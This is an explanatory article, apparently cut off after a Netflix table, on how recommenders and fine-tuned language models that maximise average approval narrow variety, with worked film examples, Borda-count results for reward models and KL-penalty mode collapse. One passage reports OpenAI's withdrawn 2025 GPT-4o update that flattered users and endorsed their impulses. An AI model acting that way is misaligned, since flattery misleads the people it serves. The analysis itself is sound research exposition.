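# Recommenders that maximise approval and the loss of variety

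## What is a recommender that maximises approval, and what counts as variety?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a collection too large for anyone to look through and shows them to a user. The items may be films, songs, news stories, shoes or other people's posts. Streaming services, online shops and social networks depend on such systems, which learn what to pick from how people responded to earlier picks. Approval is any signal that the designers take to show that a user liked a recommendation, such as a five-star rating, a thumbs-up or a film played to the end. A recommender maximises approval when its designers train or tune it to make those signals as favourable as possible on average across all users. The worry is that such a system may offer nearly everyone the same few agreeable items, because a broadly liked item can have the highest average approval without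 being anyone's favourite.

### From catalogue to list

Most large recommenders work in stages. A quick first pass cuts the catalogue down to a manageable set of candidates, and a ranking model then predicts how the user would respond to each one. The prediction is often based on collaborative filtering, which assumes that people who agreed in the past will keep agreeing. If the people whose ratings resemble Ana's all liked a certain western, the model predicts that Ana will like it too. It is also common to base the prediction on the content of the items, so that somebody who finishes a lot of westerns gets more westerns.

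The system then has to turn several predictions into one order. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a day's workshop with people from seven large platforms, and report that the core of the ranking is typically a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = w_1 \cdot P(u \text{ clicks } i) + w_2 \cdot P(u \text{ likes } i) + \dots$$

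Suppose a click has weight 1 and a like has weight 4. A video with a 30% chance of a click and a 2% chance of a like scores 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38. One with a 20% chance of a click and an 8% chance of a like scores 0.52 and goes above it, although fewer people would click on it. (Real formulas often have hundreds of further terms and adjustments.)

Many services add a last step that reorders the ranked list so that near-identical items don't sit side by side. *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) points out that reordering won't help if the candidates were all alike to begin with.

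Then the user responds, and the response becomes training data. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulated a simple version of this cycle. In each of fifteen rounds, the recommender offers each simulated shopper five products, the shopper picks one, and the pick joins that shopper's history. The researchers retrain the recommender on the longer histories before the next round. This is a feedback loop because the recommendations shape the behaviour on which the system next trains. Someone who watches a few anime clips gets more anime, so most of the new evidence about that person is about anime, and the system can't record any approval for a film it never shows.

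If $a(u,i)$ is the approval that user $u$ gives to item $i$, and the system shows user $u$ the item $i_u$, the quantity to be maximised over $n$ users is

$$\text{average approval} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u a(u, i_u).$$

The formula allows $i_u$ to differ between users. Personalisation means choosing $i_u$ based on what the system knows about each user. A system that knows nothing about individual users has to choose the same item for all of them.

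"Maximise" can mean different things within the same firm. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a firm can pursue a metric: the company's headline goals, teams' goals for six to twelve months, the one- to two-week experiments that decide whether a change is launched, and the terms of the ranking formula. A firm may rank items by predicted likes but judge its success by how many users return the next month. Approval can enter through the formula, which orders the items, or through the experiments, where the firm keeps the version that users seem to like better.

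### What counts as approval

Every signal of approval is a proxy for whether the recommendation was good for the person who got it, which the designers can't observe directly.

Ratings and thumbs come closest to an opinion, because users give them deliberately and can give bad ones. But they take effort, so most people give none. In Cider Chat, an AI chat assistant for programmers, users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). Thumbs are also coarse. Someone who thought a film was fine and someone who will rewatch it every year give the same thumbs-up, and a system that averages thumbs can't tell them apart. The reason for a thumbs-up can also be unclear. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who likes a photograph of a celebrity at the Grammys may like the Grammys, the artist or the dress.

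Clicks, plays and purchases are far more plentiful, because people produce them by using the service, but they are also harder to interpret. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) lists common problems: a click may be an accident, a purchase may be a present for somebody else, and a user who never touched an item may never have seen it. Designers usually treat this behaviour as positive feedback, so the data barely records dislike. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) observes that users now sometimes deliberately change what they do to steer their feeds.

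Watch time distinguishes videos people watched from thumbnails they only clicked. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mix of clicks and watch time. By its own account, clicks fell at first, but more people kept using the site in the long run. People can still watch a video without liking it, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 remark that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they later tell the company they didn't like it.

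Platforms do ask users whether they are satisfied, but they get very few answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, puts the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" under the player. The company attaches it to roughly 0.5% of views, and users click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, so it gets less than one response per ten thousand views. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so people who swipe away at once can't report that they were dissatisfied. It also asks only about the video just watched, and a user could truthfully answer yes for each of fifty videos and still regret spending the evening on them.

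Platforms use these few answers to train a model that predicts what everyone else would have said. One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between such predictions and real answers at about 0.2, which is weak (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none).

### Assistants that recommend

People now also ask chatbots what to watch. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of US adults used chatbots and about four in ten used them to search for information. OpenAI claims in *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT to find, understand and compare products. In a viewer survey covered in StreamTV Insider's *Rise in AI chatbot use may signal shifts for CTV content search*, only about a quarter of respondents trusted chatbots for film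 and television recommendations.

A language-model assistant has no separate list of candidates and no visible scores. The candidates are whatever titles the model is able to name, and the ranking is the order in which it names them. Yet approval shapes its answers too. After a first training on large amounts of text, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good responses, and then have it write answers that they grade with reward signals, adjusting the model so that high-graded answers become more likely. One classic source of such a signal is a pile of comparisons, in each of which a person saw two answers and chose one. From these the developers fit a reward $r$ such that

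$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

If $r(A)$ is one unit higher than $r(B)$, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being the preferred answer. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. The comparisons can therefore show which answers people prefer, but not whether either answer was good. The reward is also usually pooled over many people, with no record of whose taste it reflects, which makes it similar to average approval.

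Some developers also train their models on the reactions of ordinary users. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. But the updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, though it blamed a combination of changes rather than the new reward alone.

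### Three kinds of variety

Bengani and colleagues list many meanings of diversity in recommendation, from a mix of political viewpoints to a fair chance for small producers. Three are enough to examine whether maximising approval narrows what people get. List variety is how much the items in one set of recommendations differ from each other. Variety for one person is how wide a range of things one user is shown or chooses over time. Variety across people is how much recommendations or choices differ from one user to another.

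These can move in opposite directions. Suppose a service has four users and sixteen films: four horror films, four comedies, four westerns and four documentaries. Every evening it shows each user a list of four films.

At first the service shows Ana, Ben, Chidi and Dora the same list, with one film of each genre. List variety is at its maximum, and there is no variety across people. Then the service learns their tastes, and Ana gets the four horror films, Ben the comedies, Chidi the westerns and Dora the documentaries. List variety has fallen to its minimum, and variety across people has risen to its maximum. One could rightly criticise the service for confining each person to one genre, or rightly praise it for no longer treating them all alike.

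Now suppose the service shows all four of them only horror on Monday, comedy on Tuesday, westerns on Wednesday and documentaries on Thursday. Each evening's list has a single genre and is the same for everyone, but each person sees all four genres over the four evenings, so variety for one person is high.

Real services show the same split. In a Spotify experiment described by Bengani and colleagues, personalised podcast recommendations made each listener's streams 11.5% less diverse, while the diversity of podcasts streamed across the service rose by almost 6%. Simulations can show the opposite. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), most of the recommenders led individuals to explore more while the choices of the whole population narrowed. A claim that variety fell is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it fell for individuals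 or for the whole population.

### Putting numbers on it

Researchers use a handful of measures, and the sixteen films are enough to work each of them out.

Entropy over categories measures how evenly a set of items is spread over genres or other classes. It equals $-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of items in category $c$. A set split equally among four genres has an entropy of $-4 \times \tfrac14 \log_2 \tfrac14 = 2$ bits. Four films of one genre have an entropy of 0, and three horror films and a comedy have an entropy of about 0.81 bits.

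Catalogue coverage is the share of the catalogue that at least one user gets to see. The single mixed list covers 4/16 = 25%.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, here measures concentration, the degree to which a few items take most of the recommendations. If $s_i$ is the number of times the system shows item $i$, $m$ the number of items and $\bar{s}$ the average of the $s_i$, then

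$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |s_i - s_j|}{2m^2\bar{s}}.$$

The Gini coefficient $G$ is 0 when every item gets equal exposure and approaches 1 when one item out of a great many gets all the exposure. On one evening of the mixed list, four films have four showings each and twelve have none, so $G = (2 \times 4 \times 12 \times 4)/(2 \times 16^2 \times 1) = 0.75$.

The number of distinct first-ranked items is how many different items appear at the top of at least one user's list. It ranges from one, if all four users have the same film at the top, to four, if each has a different one. It is the natural measure for an assistant that names a single film, because its answer includes no lower-ranked items.

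Average overlap is the mean Jaccard similarity of users' lists over all pairs of users. The Jaccard similarity of two lists is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of four films with two in common have a similarity of 2/6 = 0.33.

| | Same mixed list for all | One genre per person | One genre per evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one list | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
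| Entropy of one person's four evenings | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Average overlap between users, one evening | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Distinct first-ranked films, one evening | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Coverage over four evenings | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Gini over four evenings | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Coverage and Gini are identical in the last two columns, although in one no two people ever see the same film and in the other everyone sees the same films every night. Both measure how recommendations are spread across the catalogue, so neither can stand in for a measure of variety across people. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) notes a further weakness of coverage, which is that an item counts in full even if the system recommends it only once. If one film gets 985 of a thousand showings and each of the other fifteen gets one, coverage is 100% while the Gini coefficient is 0.92.

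Entropy depends on how the categories are drawn. Ana's four horror films score zero, but a horror fan might consider a silent vampire film and a modern slasher very different. Yang and colleagues deal with this by computing entropy at several levels of Amazon's product hierarchy, which for office products runs from 5 broad categories to 152 narrow ones. Another measure averages the dissimilarity between every pair of items in a list, but somebody still has to decide what makes two items dissimilar.

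Measures of variety also depend on the data used to compute them. Yang and colleagues compute overlap on the lists that the system shows, whereas *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) computes it on users' interaction histories. The results can differ because people ignore much of what they see. Pooling users matters too. When all four users' lists from the four evenings are combined, the entropy over genres is 2 bits in every column of the table, so an entropy figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was averaged over users or computed on everyone's items together.

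## Why does maximising average approval end in a single choice?

A recommender that has no information about individual users gets the highest average approval by showing everyone the same item, however much their tastes differ.

### Four films and three groups

Suppose 100 people use a service with four films. Forty are crime fans, 35 are romance fans and 25 are horror fans. The table gives the chance that a person in each group approves of each film, and each film's average over all 100 people.

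| | Crime fans (40) | Romance fans (35) | Horror fans (25) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime film | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.535 |
| Romance | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.5025 |
| Horror film | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.3875 |
| Comedy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The crime film's average, for instance, is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.535. The comedy has the highest average, so it is the broadly liked option, although all 100 people would rather see something else. Showing each group its own favourite would raise average approval to 0.95, but the service would have to know who belongs to which group.

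The crime film can't catch up by becoming more popular with crime fans. Even if they all approved of it every time, its average would rise only to 0.555, because approval can't exceed 1 and the other 60 people mostly don't want it.

### Why a mixture never wins

The service could show the comedy on most evenings and something else now and then. Let $p_i$ be the probability that it shows film $i$, and $\bar a_i$ that film's average approval. The expected average approval is then

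$$\sum_i p_i \bar a_i,$$

which is linear in the probabilities. Call the largest of the averages $M$. Since no $\bar a_i$ exceeds $M$ and the probabilities add up to 1,

$$\sum_i p_i \bar a_i \le \sum_i p_i M = M,$$

and the two sides are equal only if $p_i = 0$ for every film whose average is below $M$. So always showing a film with the top average is optimal, and a mixture can match it only if every film in the mixture ties for first place. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point about language models. If one answer has the highest reward, the only optimum is to give that answer every time. If several answers tie, there are infinitely many optima and the objective has no preference among them.

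In the example, showing the crime film instead of the comedy lowers approval for that showing by 0.215. A lottery that matched the audience, with the crime film on 40% of evenings, the romance on 35% and the horror film on 25%, would have an average approval of 0.487. The size of the comedy's lead doesn't affect how often it is shown. If its average approval were 0.54, the service would still show it every time.

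The proof assumes that people like a film equally well however often the service shows it. Suppose instead that they tire of the comedy, so that its approval falls steadily from 0.75 when it is rare to 0.45 when it is all they see. The objective is then no longer linear, and the best policy is to show the comedy about 36% of the time and the crime film the rest of the time.

### Other ways of adding up preferences

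We can test whether averaging is to blame by applying some voting rules to the same 100 people. Each person ranks the films by how likely they are to approve of them. The Borda count gives a film 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and none for a last place. Horror fans like the crime film and the romance equally little, so each of those films gets half a point from each horror fan. We can also put the comedy up against each rival in a head-to-head vote, or count only first choices.

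| | Average approval | Borda points | Vote for the comedy against it | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 0.75 | 200 | – | 0 |
| Crime film | 0.535 | 167.5 | 60 to 40 | 40 |
| Romance | 0.5025 | 157.5 | 65 to 35 | 35 |
| Horror film | 0.3875 | 75 | 75 to 25 | 25 |

The comedy wins on average approval, on Borda points and in every head-to-head vote. It comes last on first choices, where the crime film wins. But a service that followed first choices would still show everybody the same film, and 60 of the 100 people would get a film they have at most a 30% chance of liking. Every rule here ends in a single choice because the service has to choose for people it can't tell apart, so the rule affects only which film everybody gets.

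The rules' results differ more sharply if the comedy gets worse. Suppose only 31% of each group approve of it. Its average approval is now the lowest of the four films. Everyone still ranks it second, so it still has 200 Borda points and wins every head-to-head vote, since a ranking shows which film a person prefers but not by how much.

### What a reward model learns from comparisons

The reward used to train a language-model assistant often comes from head-to-head comparisons like these, pooled over many raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what that reward measures when raters differ in ways the data does not record. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the standard they were judging by. It proves that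 the fitted reward ranks the answers by their Borda counts.

The reason lies in how the fitting works. If every pair comes up equally often, then at the best fit the wins that the reward $r$ predicts for each answer add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b \ne a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}} = \sum_{b \ne a} P(a \text{ preferred to } b).$$

An answer with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so an answer that actually wins more must get a higher reward. The sum on the right is the Borda count up to a change of scale. The comedy beats its three rivals with probabilities 0.60, 0.65 and 0.75. These add up to 2.00, which multiplied by the 100 people gives the comedy's 200 points. An assistant that learned from these people's comparisons would therefore score the comedy highest, even in the version where only 31% approve of it.

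Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the result on artificial data. They numbered a range of options from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everybody. Options from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number to half of the people and nothing to the other half, so their average value was still their own number. The reward they fitted followed the Borda count closely and departed from the average. Under these definitions, option 0.79 wins about 89% of its comparisons and option 1.0 only about 55%, although option 1.0 has the higher average value. In this example, learning from comparisons favours widely acceptable options over divisive ones more strongly than averaging does.

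That can hurt people. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, an assistant helps students apply to college, and most of its users are too well off to qualify for the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. These users prefer answers that leave the grant out, so the fitted reward favours leaving it out, even though mentioning it would be only slightly worse for the majority and much better for the minority. The paper doesn't claim that averaging is always better, however, and warns that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. It also shows that the two methods rank the options the same way when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option.

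Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the averages from the same comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their proof assumes that raters are perfectly consistent. Real raters waver more when two options are close, so their choices carry some information about how strongly they prefer one option. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended the result to raters who waver in this way. The order of the averages still can't be learned without some information about who made which comparison. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that two-way comparisons don't provide enough information and that developers need three-way ones.

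Shirali and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward, and found that it too follows the Borda count. In their example of "mediocrity promotion", one third of users love long summaries, one third love short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short have higher average rewards, yet DPO prefers medium, which wins only about 50.3% of its comparisons with either rival. They found a similar pattern in a Pew survey of 5,101 people about buying an electric car. The Borda count put "not too likely" first, which was only the second or third preference of each political group, while the average put "not at all likely" first.

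In the car survey, a modest change in which answers were compared was enough to change the Borda winner. This is awkward for developers, because the assistant's choices then depend partly on which alternatives happened to be in the training data. The comedy stays first as long as the developers draw both films in every pair from the same mix, because it does at least as well as each of its rivals against every opponent. It could still lose first place if the pairings were uneven. For example, if raters compared the comedy and the romance only with the horror film, and the crime film only with the romance, the fitted reward would rank the crime film first.

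### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers who fine-tune a language model often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a system gives each possible answer, and the reference is usually the model as it was before the fine-tuning. If $q_i$ is the probability of film $i$ under the reference, the quantity to maximise becomes

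$$J(p) = \sum_i p_i \bar a_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when $p$ equals $q$ and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. To find the optimum, define

$$p^*_i = \frac{q_i\, e^{\bar a_i/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the $p^*_i$ add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $\bar a_i = \beta(\ln p^*_i + \ln Z - \ln q_i)$. Putting this into $J$ cancels the terms in $q_i$ and leaves

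$$J(p) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p^*_i}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The second subtracts another KL divergence, which is zero only when $p = p^*$. So $p^*$ is the single best policy, and it shows each film in proportion to its reference probability times $e^{\bar a_i/\beta}$.

The table shows what this does to the four films if the reference shows them equally often.

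| | Comedy | Crime film | Romance | Horror film | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.54 |
| β = 1 | 30% | 25% | 24% | 21% | 0.56 |
| β = 0.1 | 81% | 9% | 7% | 2% | 0.70 |
| β = 0.02 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.75 |

A film's chance of being recommended grows exponentially with its approval, so ordinary differences in approval produce very large differences in exposure. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that value, a film with a one-percentage-point lead in approval is about 22,000 times as likely to be recommended as an otherwise equal rival.

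Under the same formula, $p^*$ gives every option a probability above zero if the reference does, but that probability can be too small to matter in practice. At β = 0.02, the horror film's probability is about one in 74 million, which a horror fan couldn't distinguish from zero. Some researchers have still taken the formula as reassurance. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a typical case, concludes from the nonzero probabilities that the system can't collapse, which is true only in the sense that no probability reaches exactly zero.

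The variety that remains at β = 0.1 isn't much use to anyone either. Average approval is 0.70 instead of 0.75. Crime fans approve of 73% of what they see, romance fans 71% and horror fans 66%, when the comedy alone would have given each group 75%. The service recommends the other films at random, so three out of four times it shows the horror film, the viewer isn't a horror fan.

The shares also depend on the reference policy. If it had shown the crime film 70% of the time and the others 10% each, then at β = 0.1 the comedy would have 52% of showings and the crime film 42%. At β = 0.02 the comedy would again have more than 99.9%. A lopsided reference can reduce the broadly liked option's share while β is large enough, but only by favouring whatever the system already showed.

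### Does reward maximisation itself cause the collapse?

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that fine-tuning on human preferences makes a language model's answers less varied. In 2026 researchers disagreed about why. Much of their evidence comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check. A common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A mathematics problem can have many correct solutions, all with a reward of 1. Because these solutions tie, the linearity proof does not explain why models often settle on one of them.

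Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the objective. They considered a system that improves its average reward $\bar r$ by small steps, and showed that the probabilities of any two outcomes change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i(r_i - \bar r) - p_j(r_j - \bar r).$$

Each outcome's push is multiplied by its current probability. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.8, and each correct answer earns 0.2 more than that. The common correct answer gets a push of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the rare one only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the common answer's lead grows even though the two are equally good.

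Under Sinha and colleagues' equation, the drift between tied answers slows down as the wrong answers disappear, because $\bar r$ approaches 1 and both pushes shrink towards zero. This is milder than what they describe, since they call the collapse unavoidable and say that probability ratios diverge exponentially.

Their experiments still show a strong effect. In one, two destinations on a grid had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to the first and only 7 to the second. GRPO found both early in training but ended up going to the first nearly 100% of the time, even with a bonus for randomness. They also trained language models on puzzles with a known set of valid answers, this time with a KL penalty. GRPO recovered 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers in three kinds of puzzle. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome had appeared, the figures rose to 44%, 90% and 61%. Because only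 the reward changed, this is good evidence that the usual reward signal caused much of the narrowing in these tasks.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, put more of the blame on the training process. Under the penalised optimum, two equally good answers have the same factor $e^{r/\beta}$, so they keep the ratio they had in the reference. In a toy problem with 100 actions and two separate regions of equal reward, GRPO kept both regions at every positive β that the researchers tried. They conclude that GRPO narrows a model through the way it searches, while the optimum it is searching for would preserve the variety. (Their main finding concerns a different method, in which a model learns from its own correct answers. There even the optimum can favour the answers that were already common.)

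GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and conclude that collapse is the correct solution to the penalised problem. Much of their disagreement with Nicolicioiu and colleagues is about what counts as collapse. If the reference gives one good answer a hundred times as often as another, equally rewarded one, the optimum keeps that ratio. Nicolicioiu and colleagues count this as preserving variety, while GX-Chen and colleagues count it as failing to cover the good answers. If rewards differ even slightly, both groups would expect a low β to concentrate the probabilities.

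Real models also can't represent every possible policy, and Dymetman argues that the loss of variety starts with this limit. With right-or-wrong rewards, lowering β should in theory lead to the reference policy with the wrong answers removed, which would keep plenty of variety. If the model can't represent that policy exactly, training can only approximate it. In a toy case with three correct outputs out of five, one candidate is right 93% of the time and keeps the reference's spread of correct outputs. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. At a low enough β, the second candidate scores better on the objective because it is five points more accurate.

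Training can also become stuck. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies image generators whose pictures grew more alike during fine-tuning. The paper notes that the penalty acts only on images the model produces. Once the model stops producing some kind of image, nothing in the training brings that kind back. A recommender has the same problem with films it never shows.

The length of training also seems to matter. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models from two families with five common recipes, two of which included a penalty for leaving the reference. Under all five, the models eventually concentrated on one way of solving problems, and their accuracy on a mathematics test then dropped abruptly. They also proved that a fixed penalty can't prevent concentration once the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough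 compared with β. With four films and a uniform reference, a lead of only about four times β gives the top film at least 95% of showings.

Other work points to causes beyond the reward. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 models from the Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks and found that the same training method produced different amounts of variety depending on the data. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence, because the usual direction barely penalises a model for missing some good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that reversing the direction doesn't by itself produce variety.

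If one item clearly has the highest average approval, plain maximisation already shows it every time, whichever side of this dispute is right. The dispute matters when several items have almost the same average. If the service had ten comedies that all earned 0.75, it could rotate them without lowering average approval. The experiments with tied rewards suggest that it might still end up showing only one, probably the one it was already showing most.

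## How far does personalisation prevent this?

Personalisation prevents the loss of variety completely if the system has an accurate estimate of what each user likes, but prevents very little of it if the estimate is rough. Even a good estimate can lose the part that is specific to each user when developers use it as a training reward.

### What knowing the user is worth

The value of personalisation is the average of each user's best score minus the best average score:

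$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u \max_i a(u,i) \;-\; \max_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_u a(u,i).$$

In the film example, $V = 0.95 - 0.75 = 0.20$. $V$ can't be negative, because a service that knows everyone's tastes could still show them all the same film. It is zero only if one item is best, or tied for best, for every user. Decision theorists call $V$ the expected value of perfect information.

The value of personalisation depends on how good the compromise is as well as on how much tastes differ. If everyone approved of the comedy 90% of the time, personalisation would be worth only 0.05. If the service had no comedy, the best single film would be the crime film and personalisation would be worth 0.415. The three groups' favourites are the same in all these cases.

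### How sure the system has to be

Suppose the service thinks that a user is a crime fan with probability $p$. If it is wrong, the user is a romance fan or a horror fan in the usual proportion of 35 to 25, and would approve of the crime film about 26% of the time. Showing the crime film instead of the comedy therefore gains 0.20 if the guess is right and loses 0.49 if it is wrong. The crime film is the better choice only if

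$$0.95p + 0.26(1-p) > 0.75,$$

which means $p$ has to be above about 71%. At 60%, crime is easily the user's most likely favourite, but the crime film's expected approval is only 0.67 and the comedy is still the right recommendation.

The service initially assigns a 40% probability to any given user being a crime fan, which is odds of 0.67 to 1. The threshold of 71% is odds of 2.46 to 1. By Bayes's rule, the evidence has to multiply the starting odds by 2.46/0.67, or about 3.7, to reach the threshold. This factor is larger for the other two groups.

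| | Crime fans | Romance fans | Horror fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Certainty needed to leave the comedy | 71% | 71% | 73% |
| Factor by which the evidence must favour the group | 3.7 | 4.5 | 8.3 |

If evidence builds up equally fast for everyone, the horror fans stay on the comedy longest, mainly because there are fewer of them.

A thumbs-up can provide this evidence. Suppose the service has more films in each genre, with the same approval rates as the first. After a user gives one thumbs-up to a crime film, the expected approval of another crime film is 0.752, just above the comedy's. The equivalent figures are 0.72 for romance and 0.66 for horror, so the comedy remains the better choice for those users until they approve of a second film in the genre.

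So a little knowledge is worth very little. If the service sees each user's reaction to one crime film and then makes the best choice it can, average approval rises from 0.75 to only 0.751. If it sees a reaction to one film of each genre, and the reactions are independent once the user's group is fixed, average approval reaches 0.85. That is half of the full value of personalisation, and 43% of users still get the comedy. (After these three reactions, horror fans are actually a little less likely than the others to get it, because hardly anyone else likes horror. A small group with unusual tastes can be easier to identify than its size suggests.)

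Each group approves of the comedy 75% of the time, so a user's rating of it is no evidence of which group they belong to. Showing a new user one film of each genre instead of three comedies would get about 0.83 fewer approvals. The better recommendations afterwards would make up the loss in about eight evenings, but a service that maximises approval of the next recommendation will never run that trial.

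### Sparse data and the item mean

Uncertainty about the items has much the same effect as uncertainty about the user. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, give a simple model of it. How much user $i$ would like title $j$ is $\mu_j + \theta_{ij}$, where $\mu_j$ is the title's general appeal and $\theta_{ij}$ is the user's personal taste for it. The general appeal corresponds to the item mean, the part of a predicted score that is the same for every user. The system has a good estimate of $\mu_j$ but only a noisy signal $\eta_{ij}$ of the personal part. Its best prediction is

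$$s_{ij} = \mu_j + w_j\,\eta_{ij}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\alpha_j\sigma^2}{1+\alpha_j\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of personal tastes and $\alpha_j$ is the precision of the signal, which is one divided by the variance of its noise. The weight $w_j$ is close to 0 when the signal is poor and close to 1 when it is good. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because the prediction shrinks towards the mean when the data are thin.

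For example, let $\sigma^2 = 1$, and suppose a hit drama's general appeal is 1 higher than a documentary's and everyone likes the drama equally. Under the normal distribution that Aridor and colleagues use, about 16% of users would really prefer the documentary. If the precision is 4, then $w = 0.8$, and the system recommends the documentary to about 13% of users. If the precision is 0.25, then $w = 0.2$, and the system recommends the documentary to only about 1.3% of users, so most of the people who would have preferred it get the drama instead.

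If the assumptions about tastes and noise are right, shrinkage gives the most accurate predictions the system can make, and giving its noisy signals more weight would lead it to recommend worse films on average. Aridor and colleagues point out that some pull towards the popular titles remains at any finite precision. The pull is strongest for titles with few viewers, because they generate the least data.

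Personalisation is hardest for new users, because the system has no information about them. TikTok (2023) explains that it invites new users to pick interests such as pets or travel, and that those who don't pick any start with a general feed of popular videos. MovieLens, a film recommendation site, asks people to rate some films when they register. Asking users provides evidence sooner, but answering takes effort, and people may rate films carelessly or from old memories.

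Other methods get more out of the little data a user has provided. Matrix factorisation, a classic form of collaborative filtering, represents each user and each item by a short list of numbers and predicts approval from how well the two lists match. If the fitting favours average values when there is little evidence, a user with two or three ratings is treated as close to average and gets predictions close to each item's mean. *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (Mnih and Salakhutdinov, 2007) improved predictions for such users by assuming that people who have rated similar sets of films have similar tastes, so that a user's choice of films to rate is also evidence, whatever ratings they gave.

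A new item has the same problem, since nobody has responded to it yet. Content-based recommenders can still match it to users by its genre or cast, if somebody has described it well enough.

### What personalisation is worth at Netflix

Netflix researchers have estimated how much personalisation adds. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of viewing choices to about two million US users over 35 days, then simulated replacing Netflix's recommender with something simpler. They measured engagement as the chance that a user plays anything in a given period, and concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, which rises when a few titles take large shares.

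| Replacement for the current recommender | Engagement | Concentration (HHI) |
|---|---|---|
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

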